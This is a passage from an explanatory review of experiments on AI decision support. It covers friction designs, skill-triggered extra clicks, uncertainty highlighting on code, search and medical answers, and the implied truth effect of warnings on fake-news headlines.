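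The program uses Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action in each state. This "Q-value" is the action's immediate reward plus the value of the states it tends to lead to. The program works through the record, adjusting its estimates to fit what happened, until they settle. The finished policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Suppose that in one state people had answered 40% of questions correctly with a recommendation and 60% with no help. If the choice had no effect on later questions, a policy trained for accuracy would offer no help in that state.

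Two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, tested the finished policies. People who used the accuracy policy made significantly more accurate decisions than people with any other AI support. They also achieved complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Learning was harder to improve. People learned more with the policy trained for learning than with the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only if they were low in need for cognition.

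The researchers also found that people low in need for cognition were unlikely to click the button for help. When help is on demand, many of them probably go without it, which protects them when the AI is wrong but deprives them of good advice when it's right.

The main weakness is that the program had perfect information about whether each recommendation was right. This is equivalent to a flag with 100% sensitivity and 100% precision, which no working tool could have. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it to keep other influences out of the results. Some of the improvement probably came from withholding wrong recommendations rather than from matching the help to the person. With a flag that found only 60% of errors, as in the insurance example, the policy would treat the other 40% as correct and might present them without friction.

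Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues cite other adaptive systems, by Noti and Chen and by Ma and colleagues, that used models of the human decision-maker to choose when to show AI support. Both groups also reported complementarity.

### Unlocking the AI by starting the work

Friction can also depend on what the user has done so far, which avoids having to predict when the AI will be wrong. *Who Thinks First?* tested one such design, Engage-to-Unlock, on people writing an essay about the four-day workweek. They had summaries of four sources and a chatbot that at first would coach them but not write for them. Once their draft contained a position and at least one supporting argument, they could switch the chatbot to a mode that would write text. A language model checked the draft, and a circular indicator showed how close the writer was to unlocking that mode.

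One comparison group had an ordinary chatbot that would write text from the start, and another had no AI. A third, "time-matched" group was meant to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting. Each member got the writing mode after the same delay as one of the Engage-to-Unlock participants, whatever state their own draft was in. Afterwards, all 398 participants judged eight short AI-written passages about the same sources without AI help. Four of the passages contained an error.

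| | Ordinary chatbot | Time-matched | Engage-to-Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Prompts sent to the chatbot | 3.4 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Share of essay matching the AI's text | 47% | 25% | 27% |
| Errors both found and correctly classified | 38% | 45% | 44% |

Engage-to-Unlock participants spent about five minutes more on writing and five minutes less on judging the passages than people who had the ordinary chatbot, so total time was almost the same. They reported more effort (5.15 against 4.47 out of 7), but not significantly more frustration. They were better at naming the type of error they had found (90% correct against 78%), but they did not find significantly more errors. The difference in the table's last row is also not significant.

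Compared with the time-matched group, Engage-to-Unlock participants sent more prompts and judged the passages about three minutes faster. But the two groups did not differ significantly in writing time, effort, use of the AI's text or accuracy, so delay may explain much of the difference between Engage-to-Unlock and the ordinary chatbot.

Coaching may also explain some of it. The ordinary chatbot had no coaching mode, while Engage-to-Unlock participants sent about four-fifths of their prompts to the coach. Of the 98 people who unlocked the writing mode, only 46 used it.

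The time-matched comparison also had practical problems. The researchers recruited that group later, so its members were not randomly assigned. Thirty-four of the 94 never got the writing mode before submitting their essays, 14 of them because of a timer fault. Of the 60 who did get it, 16 had nothing on the page when it became available. Waiting doesn't guarantee that people have started thinking, but it is uncertain from this experiment how much the thinking adds.

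### Paying for thought instead of forcing it

A reward can encourage people to think while leaving them free to accept the AI's answer. The image-classification experiment by Holstein and colleagues tested this approach, and their model gives the right size for the bonus. A person who accepts too many AI answers to save effort needs an expected bonus equal to that effort:

bonus = effort / *P*(she is right)

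In the earlier example, the effort was worth 1 point and she would be right 80% of the time, so the bonus should be 1.25 points. She would then accept the AI's answer only when it was at least as likely to be right as her own. A bonus of 3 points would be too large, because she would ignore any AI answer that was less than 94% likely to be right. Too large a bonus for independent work could explain why the blanket bonus made accuracy slightly worse.

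The targeted bonus, which applied only when the AI's confidence was low, changed behavior mostly where Holstein and colleagues intended. People accepted the AI's answer outright on 10% of images with a bonus and 45% of those without. But outright acceptance also fell, from 73% to 52%, on images where the AI tends to outperform people.

Accuracy on those images rose anyway, from 81.4% to 87.1%, perhaps because many people who chose to solve an image then entered the AI's answer. Accuracy fell slightly, from 61.3% to 59.9%, on images where people and the AI tend to do equally well.

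People with the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental load than people with no bonus. The higher load accounted for about a quarter of the drop in the number of images they completed. Deciding each time whether an image is worth the effort may itself be tiring.

Bonuses also depend on someone finding out which answers were right. Holstein and colleagues suggest using them in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, because organizations in those fields record individual decisions and can often observe the outcomes later. They expect bonuses to be harder to use where quality is subjective, results are slow to appear or workers earn a fixed salary.

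### Whether people accept the friction

Friction protects nobody if people refuse to use it or find a way around it. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, published in August 2026, reports how 24 people reacted to six kinds of friction. Each person wrote a short paragraph with each kind, plus one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI. All six kinds increased workload, frustration and writing time compared with the ordinary chatbot. On average, people took longer with each kind than when writing without AI. However, they felt more ownership of what they wrote.

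Frustration depended heavily on the design. One design rejected prompts shorter than 20 words and limited the reply to about half the length of the prompt. Another hid the AI's response again after 15 seconds. Each increased frustration more than three times as much as asking people to draft their own response first, which is the design closest to cognitive forcing. But drafting first was the only design that did not significantly improve people's memory of what they had written.

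Some participants got around the rules. One met the minimum prompt length by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text into new prompts. When the researchers asked participants to describe their ideal tool, many wanted to turn friction on and off to suit the task. One was happy to answer guiding questions while looking for ideas but wanted direct answers to specific requests.

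If people can switch friction off, those who rely most on the AI may be the first to do so. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, describe a possible example from a study of six designers. The AI's ideas arrived with words missing, one word at a time, or as cryptic metaphors. One designer found the metaphors liberating. Another, who had copied the AI's ideas word for word when there was no friction, rejected all three versions as obstacles.

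A third designer also disliked the friction and gave up on the metaphors altogether. The metaphors always came last, so tiredness may have played a part. With only six people, the study can suggest who might resist friction but not how common resistance is. Kocaballi and colleagues recommend explaining what the friction is for and letting people opt out, but note that these two measures may work against each other.

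Selective friction interrupts people less often than blanket friction, but it may not annoy them proportionately less, since a rare interruption could be more jarring than one they expect.

It's also unclear whether a visible reason for the friction helps. Engage-to-Unlock participants had to unlock the writing mode through their own work, while the time-matched group got it on a schedule unrelated to what they did. The two groups gave almost identical ratings for how much the chatbot disrupted their writing (3.17 and 3.12 out of 7). This is only indirect evidence, because the time-matched group also saw a progress indicator, replayed from someone else's session.

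A direct test would keep the forced step the same and change only how often it appeared or whether the tool explained why it had appeared. None of these three studies of users' reactions did that. The test would also have to run long enough for people to get used to the step or tired of it. The designers spent only seven minutes on each task, and people using the ordinary chatbot in the August study finished a paragraph in about three minutes.

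## An extra click where the user knows more than the AI

An extra click is about the least friction a tool can add. Collins and colleagues required one only on topics where the user had outscored the language model. Such a tool would slow down an expert but not a beginner on the same question.

### The quiz and the red box

The researchers recruited 100 people in the US and randomly assigned 53 to a friction group and 47 to a comparison group. Everyone answered 60 multiple-choice questions on US foreign policy, elementary mathematics, high school computer science and high school biology. The first 20 questions, five per topic, were a quiz without AI. On the other 40, participants could click a button to highlight the AI's predicted answer. After each of those 40 questions, they learned whether they had been right and, if they had looked at the AI's answer, whether it had been right.

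In the comparison group, one press of the button showed the prediction. In the friction group, on any topic where a person's quiz score was higher than the AI's average, the first press opened a red box with a second button. Text in the box asked whether they really wanted to see the prediction and gave both scores, for example 3 out of 10 for the AI and 4 out of 10 for the user. People who tied with the AI saw no box. The paper's formula has its inequality reversed, which would put the box on topics where the AI is better, but the text and the head counts both fit the rule described here.

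The AI was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The researchers lowered its accuracy on foreign policy and computer science so that the box would appear often on some topics and rarely on others. Each topic has five quiz questions, and the AI's accuracy on the topic determines how many the user must answer correctly for the box to appear.

| Topic | AI's accuracy | Quiz score that triggers the box | People who met it (of 53) | Accuracy, comparison group | Accuracy, friction group |
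|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | 30% | 2 of 5 | 42 | 40% | 46% |
| Mathematics | about 30% | 2 of 5 | 49 | 67% | 66% |
| Computer science | 60% | 4 of 5 | 12 | 55% | 58% |
| Biology | about 90% | 5 of 5 | 0 | 67% | 67% |

Buçinca and colleagues had counted it as cognitive forcing when users had to click once to see the AI's suggestion. The experiment therefore compares two clicks with one, and users can click without thinking in both cases.

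### Fewer requests, even in biology

The friction group looked at the AI's answers significantly less often on all four topics. Where there were two buttons, the researchers counted only the second press as a look, so backing out at the red box did not count. Accuracy did not change significantly on any topic.

This drop in AI use is what a designer would want in foreign policy and mathematics, where the AI is right 30% of the time, barely better than guessing among four options. But the friction group also asked for less help than the comparison group in biology, where nobody saw the box. At least 49 of the 53 had seen it on another topic. Such spillover can also increase trust, as when warnings on some headlines make readers trust the unmarked ones more.

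Biology also gives the clearest evidence of spillover. On the other topics, people who encountered the box had by definition done well in the quiz, so they might have clicked less anyway, as Collins and colleagues point out. In biology, the two randomly assigned groups differed only in their experience on the other topics.

Unfortunately, the AI was most useful in biology. It was right about 90% of the time, while participants were right 67% of the time, even though they could see its answers with one click. Both groups would have done better if they had looked at the AI's answer every time and copied it.

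### A lower opinion of the AI, or a higher one of themselves

Collins and colleagues suggest two causes. People told that the AI is weak at mathematics may conclude that it is weak in general, and people told that they do better than it may feel more capable on other topics too. At the end of the session, participants estimated how many questions out of 100 the AI would get right on each topic, and how many they would get right without its help.

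| Topic | AI, comparison group | AI, friction group | Self, comparison group | Self, friction group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | 53 | 45 | 35 | 47 |
| Mathematics | 63 | 57 | 47 | 58 |
| Computer science | 58 | 53 | 25 | 36 |
| Biology | 60 | 55 | 40 | 48 |

Every difference is in the direction the two explanations predict, but none is convincing by itself. The largest is about 1.3 times its standard error, and the usual threshold is about 2. The same people gave all four estimates, so the agreement between topics is weaker evidence than it seems. They also gave the estimates at the end. Someone who had avoided the AI in biology had seen few of its correct answers, so a low opinion of it could be a result of clicking less as well as a cause.

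The comparison group's estimates for the AI were 63 in mathematics, where it deserved about 30, and 60 in biology, where it deserved about 90. People in this group seem to have held one general opinion of the AI rather than a separate one for each of the four topics, so bad news about one topic could easily affect their view of the rest.

Other experiments have found this kind of transfer. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people judge whether an AI's answers were right and bet up to 10 cents on each judgment. When the AI gave confidently wrong answers to one type of question, either mathematics or trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, on the other.

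In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Each extra 10 points in people's rating of the AI at the end of one task went with a rating about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Part of that could be because some people trust all AI. However, the order of tasks was random, and the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting rating when the analysis left out people's own earlier ratings.

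Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover between unrelated tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. Someone who doesn't know how well an AI does at biology has some reason to go by how well it does at mathematics. But language models have odd combinations of strengths. A person who failed elementary mathematics would probably struggle with high school biology, and this model didn't. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) found that people who had seen one answer were better at predicting how another person would do on a second question than how a language model would. People may also generalize more broadly from a machine's failures than from a person's. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found this pattern in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, though it looked at failures in government services, not quiz topics.

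There is also support for the self-confidence explanation. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, among people with the same opinion of the AI, those who felt more confident themselves were less likely to hand it a question. A one-point difference in opinion of the AI had a somewhat larger effect than a one-point difference in self-confidence. In biology, though, the friction group's opinion of the AI was only 5 points lower, while its self-estimate was 8 points higher. Under their model, those two differences would have roughly equal effects and together would cut the chance of handing over a question from 50% to about 45%. This is only a rough guide because the two studies used different tasks, but it gives no reason to prefer one cause to the other.

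The two may be hard to separate. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), which tested an exercise in debugging an AI, warns that showing people the AI's weaknesses can lead them to rely on it too little, and says they may overestimate themselves and underestimate the AI. The red box showed the two scores together, which could encourage both mistakes.

Habit is a simpler possible explanation. Someone who has seen the red box several times may start to expect it every time and stop pressing the first button, regardless of how well they think the AI knows biology.

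The spillover may sustain itself, whatever starts it, because people who don't look never find out that the AI is usually right. Its direction may also vary between people. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, the AI's occasional refusals made self-described experts more willing to accept its advice, but tended to make other users less willing.

### Fewer clicks and fewer errors

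Collins and colleagues describe the drop in clicks as a reduction in overreliance, but a click shows only that someone looked at the AI's answer. Several participants said they had already chosen an answer and wanted to see whether the AI agreed. One sometimes clicked out of curiosity, especially on mathematics questions, after noticing that the AI often got them wrong. Preventing these clicks doesn't prevent errors. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the AI had changed anyone's mind, because they recorded only final answers.

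The steady accuracy figures don't show that friction had no effect, because the experiment was too small to detect the gain in foreign policy or the loss in biology that one would expect. Suppose friction led people to use their own answer instead of the AI's on one question in five. In foreign policy, where the AI was right 30% of the time, accuracy would rise by 0.2 × (45 − 30) = 3 percentage points if people's own answers were right 45% of the time. In biology, where the AI was right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall by 0.2 × (90 − 65) = 5 points if people's own answers were right 65% of the time. Based on the standard errors, each measured difference has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The true effect could therefore be anything from a 7-point loss to a 19-point gain in foreign policy, and from a 13-point loss to a 13-point gain in biology.

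The five-question quiz is another weak point. Someone guessing at random among four options had a 37% chance of getting at least two questions right, which was enough to bring up the box in mathematics or foreign policy. In computer science, where the cutoff was four, someone exactly as good as the AI had a 34% chance of reaching it and reading that they were better. Someone who was in fact better, with an 80% chance of getting each question right, had a 26% chance of missing it.

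Errors of this kind matter more as models improve. Current models answer nearly all questions at this level correctly. Against a model with 98% accuracy, only a perfect quiz score would trigger the box, but a person who is right 95% of the time has a 77% chance of a perfect score on five questions. The tool would then show her an average of 10 out of 10 and discourage her from consulting an AI that is more accurate than she is. A longer quiz would make this less likely, but it would take more of everyone's time, and the short one already took up a third of the questions. Relative skill looks like a more practical trigger where an organization has long records of each person's accuracy and some people clearly outperform the AI.

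Such a rule can also be unfair. Collins and colleagues note that if measured skill differs between demographic groups, some groups will have to work harder than others to get the same help.

### Separating the click from the reminder

The red box combined an extra press, a question worded to discourage users and a comparison of scores. The comparison may explain most of the box's effect. One participant called the prompt "a major factor" because it showed they were twice as likely to be right without the AI. The extra press took only a moment, and everyone already had to wait at least 15 seconds before moving on. If the scores alone account for the effect, a designer could show them beside the first button and remove the extra step.

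A larger effort can reduce use of AI advice even without a reminder. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played a forecasting game in which they could see an AI assistant's recommendation by typing a code within a time limit. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with four-character codes and 25% with ten-character codes. The share of rounds in which they tried fell less, from 54% to 42%, so much of the drop came from people running out of time or mistyping. The longer codes also always came later in the game, so some of the drop may be due to boredom.

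*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a tool that made people wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's advice, but only when their trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. The pause reduced inappropriate reliance and made final decisions more accurate, without reminding people of anyone's score. These outcomes are closer to what matters, but the pause let people reconsider advice they had already seen, whereas the extra click comes before they see any.

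Isolating the effect of the click would take four groups: one with neither addition, one with a neutrally worded second button, one with the scores beside the first button, and one with both. The researchers would need to randomly assign people who beat the AI to these groups, so that the groups were equally skilled. Participants would give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which would show how often the AI led them to abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one. *Who Thinks First?* isolated the delay in a similar way, by giving one group the delay without the requirement to start work.

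To study spillover, the experiment would also need a topic where no group sees the box or any scores, preferably one where the AI is strong. Asking people about that topic before and after they first see the box on another topic could show whether their opinion of the AI or of themselves had changed. Judging by the spread in the original results, detecting a 5-point change in accuracy would require more than 600 people per group.

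Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, or a replication of the original, which Collins and colleagues presented at a machine-learning workshop in 2024. Later studies changed the design. Sargeant and colleagues tied their yellow flag to the model's uncertainty. The six chatbot designs in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* slowed down every exchange, regardless of the user's skill.

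## Highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer

The red box in the experiment by Collins and colleagues discouraged people from looking at an answer at all. Highlighting leaves the answer in view and marks only the parts most likely to be wrong, which helps most when the answer is long. An AI's summary of an insurance policy might contain twenty claims, one of them wrong, that each take a minute to check. If the whole summary carries a warning, the reader needs 20 minutes to check it. Highlighting three doubtful claims reduces that to three minutes, provided the mistake is among them.

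A highlight doesn't force readers to check an answer, so it catches mistakes only if they choose to. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between doubting an AI's answer, checking it against another source, and relying on it. Nearly all the studies it reviewed measured reliance, but few directly measured doubt or checking. This is a serious gap for research on highlights because a reader can treat a highlight as a reason to check or as a substitute for checking.

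### Three ways to choose what to mark

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and a tool can color the tokens whose probability was low. For words made of several tokens, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, average the logarithms of the token probabilities:

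word uncertainty = 1 − exp(average of log *p*)

Suppose a model writes "uncertainty" as "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 40%, 90% and 100%. The average of the probabilities' natural logarithms is −0.34, and exp(−0.34) is 0.71, so the word's uncertainty is 29%. Averaging keeps long words from looking doubtful just because they have more parts, but here it also hides how unlikely the first part was.

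A tool can instead ask the model to state its confidence, either in the whole answer or in each step of its reasoning. This gives a figure for each claim, and readers can check a claim more easily than a single word. The drawback is the overconfidence Karnatak and colleagues warned about.

The third method uses records of earlier corrections to estimate how likely a person is to change or delete each token. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) call this an "edit model" in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*.

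A token with low probability isn't necessarily wrong, because its probability also depends on how many other good continuations there were. If five names would suit a new variable in a program equally well, the model might give each a 20% probability. Whichever name it picks will look doubtful, even though all five are fine.

A probable word can also be part of a false claim. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, one question was whether spironolactone is an FDA-approved drug for treating acne. It isn't, but the AI's answer began with the claim that it is. Once the model had written "is", the rest of the sentence mostly repeated the question, so those words were probably easy to predict. Coloring improbable words could easily leave such a sentence unmarked.

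### Two kinds of highlight on the same code

Vasconcelos and colleagues compared highlights based on token probabilities with those based on likely edits. The code came from Codex, an OpenAI model they used in June 2022. Codex made mistakes on beginners' exercises that current models rarely make, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much programmers gain from highlights today, but it still shows how much the choice of method can matter.

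Thirty programmers at a large US technology company each corrected Codex's code for three Python exercises, with up to ten minutes per exercise. The code had no highlights in one exercise, highlights on improbable tokens in another, and highlights on tokens likely to need editing in the third. To find the tokens likely to need editing, the researchers had nine other programmers correct the same code, six per exercise, and highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. The two methods highlighted almost the same amount of code, 205 characters for improbable tokens and 203 for likely edits.

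| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per exercise | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (out of 7) | n/a | 2.9 | 3.9 |

With the edit-based highlights, programmers were significantly faster than with the probability-based ones and added significantly less code than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed were not significant. Since so many people ran out of time, the averages probably understate the differences in speed.

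The probability-based highlights often fell on correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", where a new piece of code begins and the model has many ways to continue. They missed a wrong function name and a keyword that Python doesn't use, both of which the edit-based highlights marked. In another exercise, the edit-based highlights marked only a stray "0", the one thing people had to delete to pass the tests.

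Programmers changed 65% of the tokens marked by the edit-based highlights, compared with 47% of the same tokens without highlighting. They changed 26% of the improbable tokens with highlighting and 23% without it. Highlighting alone evidently did little to make people change code that looked fine to them.

This was close to a best case for the edit model, because it had data on people correcting the same code it marked. A working tool would have to predict edits to new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on the corrections that users of commercial coding tools already make. Those records would include changes made for taste, such as renaming a variable. They would also leave out mistakes that users tend to overlook, so the edit model would fail to mark the ones people most need help finding.

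### Code that isn't there

The code in the exercise with the stray "0" also handled one special case wrongly, and the tests the programmers could run didn't check that case. Deleting the "0" made the code pass those tests but didn't fix the special case. A highlight can mark only text that exists, so it can't point to missing code.

Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights submitted code with this gap, as did three of the ten with probability-based highlights and two of the eleven with none. The three with edit-based highlights submitted after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 minutes for the three with probability-based highlights and 7.5 for the two with none. Those with edit-based highlights may have stopped looking once they had dealt with the highlight, but eight people are too few to tell. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest putting notes in the margin where something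 may be missing, although a tool would still have to predict the omission.

Several programmers said they took the absence of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct. By a rough calculation, however, the highlights led people to edit the marked code more without editing the rest any less. People with edit-based highlights left 87% of unmarked tokens alone. People without highlights left 79% of all tokens alone, but that figure includes the tokens that most needed changing. The averages imply that the highlights covered about 23% of the code, and that people without highlights also left about 87% of the remaining tokens alone.

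### A wrong figure in a car search

Highlights can help people find mistakes when a decision depends on one or two facts that are easy to look up. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had people choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length.

In the first experiment, 90 people in the US made five such choices using either a conventional search engine or a tool based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. People with the AI tool finished faster, and they were about as accurate as the others when its information was reliable. The fifth choice always included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner because the tool often gave its cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down, as the task required. This error made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller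 one, and people relied too much on the wrong figure.

In the second experiment, some users of the AI tool saw color-coded highlights based on confidence. They spotted incorrect information substantially more often and made more accurate decisions, while most other measures barely changed.

Highlighting suited this task well because people could see exactly which number to check and could check it with another search. But the 4Runner mistake suggests how colors might fail. The seats-up figure is a real measurement of the right vehicle, so a model could give it with high confidence. A color scheme based on confidence would leave it unmarked, or even color it as reliable. People who had learned to trust the colors would have less reason to look it up.

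### Medical answers marked at three levels of detail

In a 2026 study, Villavicencio and colleagues tested highlights on questions that are much harder to check. The 192 participants were in the US, nearly all had a degree, and none worked in medicine. Everyone answered the same eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Four of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could open the sources listed with each answer or search the web.

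The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four groups. One saw the answers without any measure of uncertainty. The other three saw the same text with one of these additions:

- a red bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for or against it, with an uncertainty figure for each
- red shading on individual words, based on token probabilities, with a slider to choose how uncertain a word had to be before the tool marked it

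| | No marks | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the additions significantly changed accuracy. Shading words made people significantly more likely to agree with the AI, by about six percentage points both when it was right and when it was wrong. Because half the answers were wrong, the gains and losses cancelled out.

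Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marking a few words in red may make the rest of an answer look sound, just as warnings on some headlines can make unmarked ones look sound. Some participants said the shading guided their attention, while others called it visual noise. The evidence for the increase is not strong, since the study tested about ten outcomes and one or two might differ by chance.

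When reasoning steps were marked, however, people clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without marks, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They reported relying on the AI's answer more often (74.3% compared with 67.5%) but didn't agree with it more often. Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that people used the diagram instead of outside sources.

People who saw marks on reasoning steps seem to have skipped searches mostly when the AI was right. They searched on 15.7% of questions when it was right and 33.9% when it was wrong. People without marks searched on 34.2% of questions overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. The diagram may therefore have helped people decide when to search.

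Even so, they agreed with wrong answers about as often as people who saw no marks. They didn't finish significantly faster either, perhaps because reading the diagram took up the time they saved on searching.

The bar for the whole answer produced no clear benefit, although its figures were fairly informative. The four wrong answers had stated uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, so a cutoff of 50% would have flagged three of them, along with at least one right answer at 52%. One participant said they had to "really dig" when the figure was around 50%. But checking helps only if people can recognize the right answer when they find it. Another participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, yet got only half the questions right.

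The experiment can't show that the level of detail alone caused these differences. The word marks came from token probabilities, while the other two additions used the model's stated confidence. The displays also looked different, and the diagram laid out the argument as well as the uncertainty. A diagram without any percentages might have reduced link-clicking just as much.

### A highlight in the wrong place

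Eye tracking can show what people stop looking at when a highlight draws their attention. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) had people inspect images of chocolate molds, each holding 81 bars, for a single faulty bar. A simulated AI first announced whether the mold was faulty. In half the experiment, a red box also showed where the AI had supposedly found the fault. The box marked the evidence for a verdict rather than a doubtful part of an answer, but here the question is also whether people search beyond the mark.

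In the second of two experiments, with 30 people and faults that were hard to see, the boxes cut the overall error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. When the box was in the right place, errors fell from 32.7% to 1.9%. When the mold was faulty but the box surrounded an intact bar, errors rose from 29.3% to 54.1%.

On molds with a misplaced box, people spent 1.6 seconds looking at the area outside both the box and the fault, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked directly at the fault 54% of the time, compared with 75% without a box. Many seem to have checked the box, found nothing wrong there, and concluded that the whole mold was fine. This was underreliance, because they rejected a correct verdict from the AI even though they had checked the area it pointed to.

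The boxes still prevented far more errors than they caused, because most were in the right place. If the error rates stayed the same, boxes on faulty molds would do more good than harm as long as at least 45% were correctly placed. That figure is only a guide, since people would probably heed the boxes less if they were often wrong.

The boxes did not clearly make people less careful when no box appeared. On molds where the AI had missed the fault, the error rate rose from 43.1% to 50.9% in the part of the experiment with boxes, but the difference was not significant. People looked at the fault just as often as before. Two-thirds of the molds contained a fault, so participants had good reason to keep searching. Inspectors in a factory where faults are rare would have much less reason to do so.

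### Flags that people ignored

People may also see a useful mark and ignore it. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied 18 medical students and graduates as they labeled terms in clinical notes, such as drugs and symptoms, by matching each one to an entry in a medical vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. In one part of the study, most of them received notes in which software had already suggested labels for many terms. They could accept a suggestion with one click, change it or delete it.

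One group of five also saw a star on high-confidence labels and an exclamation mark on low-confidence ones. The high-confidence labels were right 90% of the time and the low-confidence ones 70%. About a third of the labels were low-confidence, giving a flag sensitivity of about 60% and a flag precision of 30%, the same as in the insurance example.

The flags made no noticeable difference to how often people corrected wrong labels. Participants said they gave them little attention. With only five people in the group, the study could have missed a modest effect, but their comments suggest that any effect was small. They may have felt little need for the flags, since the typical participant who received suggestions already corrected or rejected more than four-fifths of the wrong labels.

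The suggestions themselves had a larger effect on the text they left unmarked. People with suggestions labeled a median of 58% of the terms the software had passed over, compared with 74% for people without them. Compared with their own earlier work, those with suggestions did 12% worse on average, while the others did 4% better. Yet every participant with suggestions believed the suggestions had made the remaining terms easier to label. Users' own reports are therefore a poor way to tell whether a highlight helps them look elsewhere.

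Levy and colleagues propose hiding the suggestions during a first round of labeling and showing them in a second. People would then search the whole note before the software drew their attention to parts of it. The same order might also work for other highlights, but it would lose much of the time they are meant to save.

### When a highlight replaces the check

A highlight directs people's checking when they have a good way to find out whether the marked part is right. The SUV shoppers could run another search and the programmers could run tests, so both had evidence from somewhere other than the highlight. People with the medical questions had no such quick test. Some of the listed sources had broken or irrelevant links, and a layperson could easily misread the good ones. An uncertainty figure was one of the few clues people could use easily, so it's understandable that some treated it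 as the result of a check.

This substitution does little harm if the figures are accurate and the outside check would have added nothing. It is dangerous when a model is confidently wrong, because only the outside source could then reveal the mistake. The wording of a mark may also matter. A reader who sees "not confirmed by a source" can look for one, while a reader who sees "42% uncertain" mainly has to decide whether 42% is acceptable.

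Even when a highlight gets people to check one passage carefully, they may skip the rest of the answer. If they do, they will miss every unflagged error and every omission. A separate question about what the answer leaves out could help with omissions, because it doesn't depend on marking existing text.

None of these five studies required people to do anything about a mark before moving on. A tool could make the user open a source before accepting a highlighted figure, which would turn the highlight into selective friction in the strict sense. This would prevent people from ignoring marks the way the clinical annotators did, but it could also strengthen the impression that unmarked text needs no checking. A fair test would include planted errors in both marked and unmarked passages and record, for each kind, how often people checked the passage and how often they found the error.

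## Warnings on some headlines and belief in the rest

Studies of fake news have used much larger samples than the studies of highlights to test how marks affect unmarked items. After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began attaching warnings to stories that outside fact-checkers had disputed. False stories are much quicker to write than to check, so most carried no warning. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked whether readers would take the lack of a warning as a sign that a story was true.

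### What a missing warning is worth as evidence

Pennycook and colleagues start with a model of a reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Before looking for a warning, the reader gives a headline a probability *t* of being true. She believes that fact-checkers examine a share *c* of all headlines and misjudge a share *e* of those they examine. A true headline then has a probability of 1 − *ce* of carrying no warning, and a false one has a probability of 1 − *c*(1 − *e*). Bayes' rule gives

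P(true | no warning) = *t*(1 − *ce*) / [*t*(1 − *ce*) + (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*(1 − *e*))]

The result is higher than *t* if the checkers are right more than half the time. This rise in belief is called the implied truth effect. David Rand, one of the researchers, calls the inference "perfectly rational" in MIT News' *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*.

Suppose half of 100 headlines are true. Fact-checkers examine 20 true and 20 false ones and misjudge 10% of each, so they put warnings on 18 false headlines and 2 true ones. Of the 80 headlines without a warning, 48 are true, so a reader is justified in relaxing enough to raise her belief in an unmarked headline from 50% to 60%.

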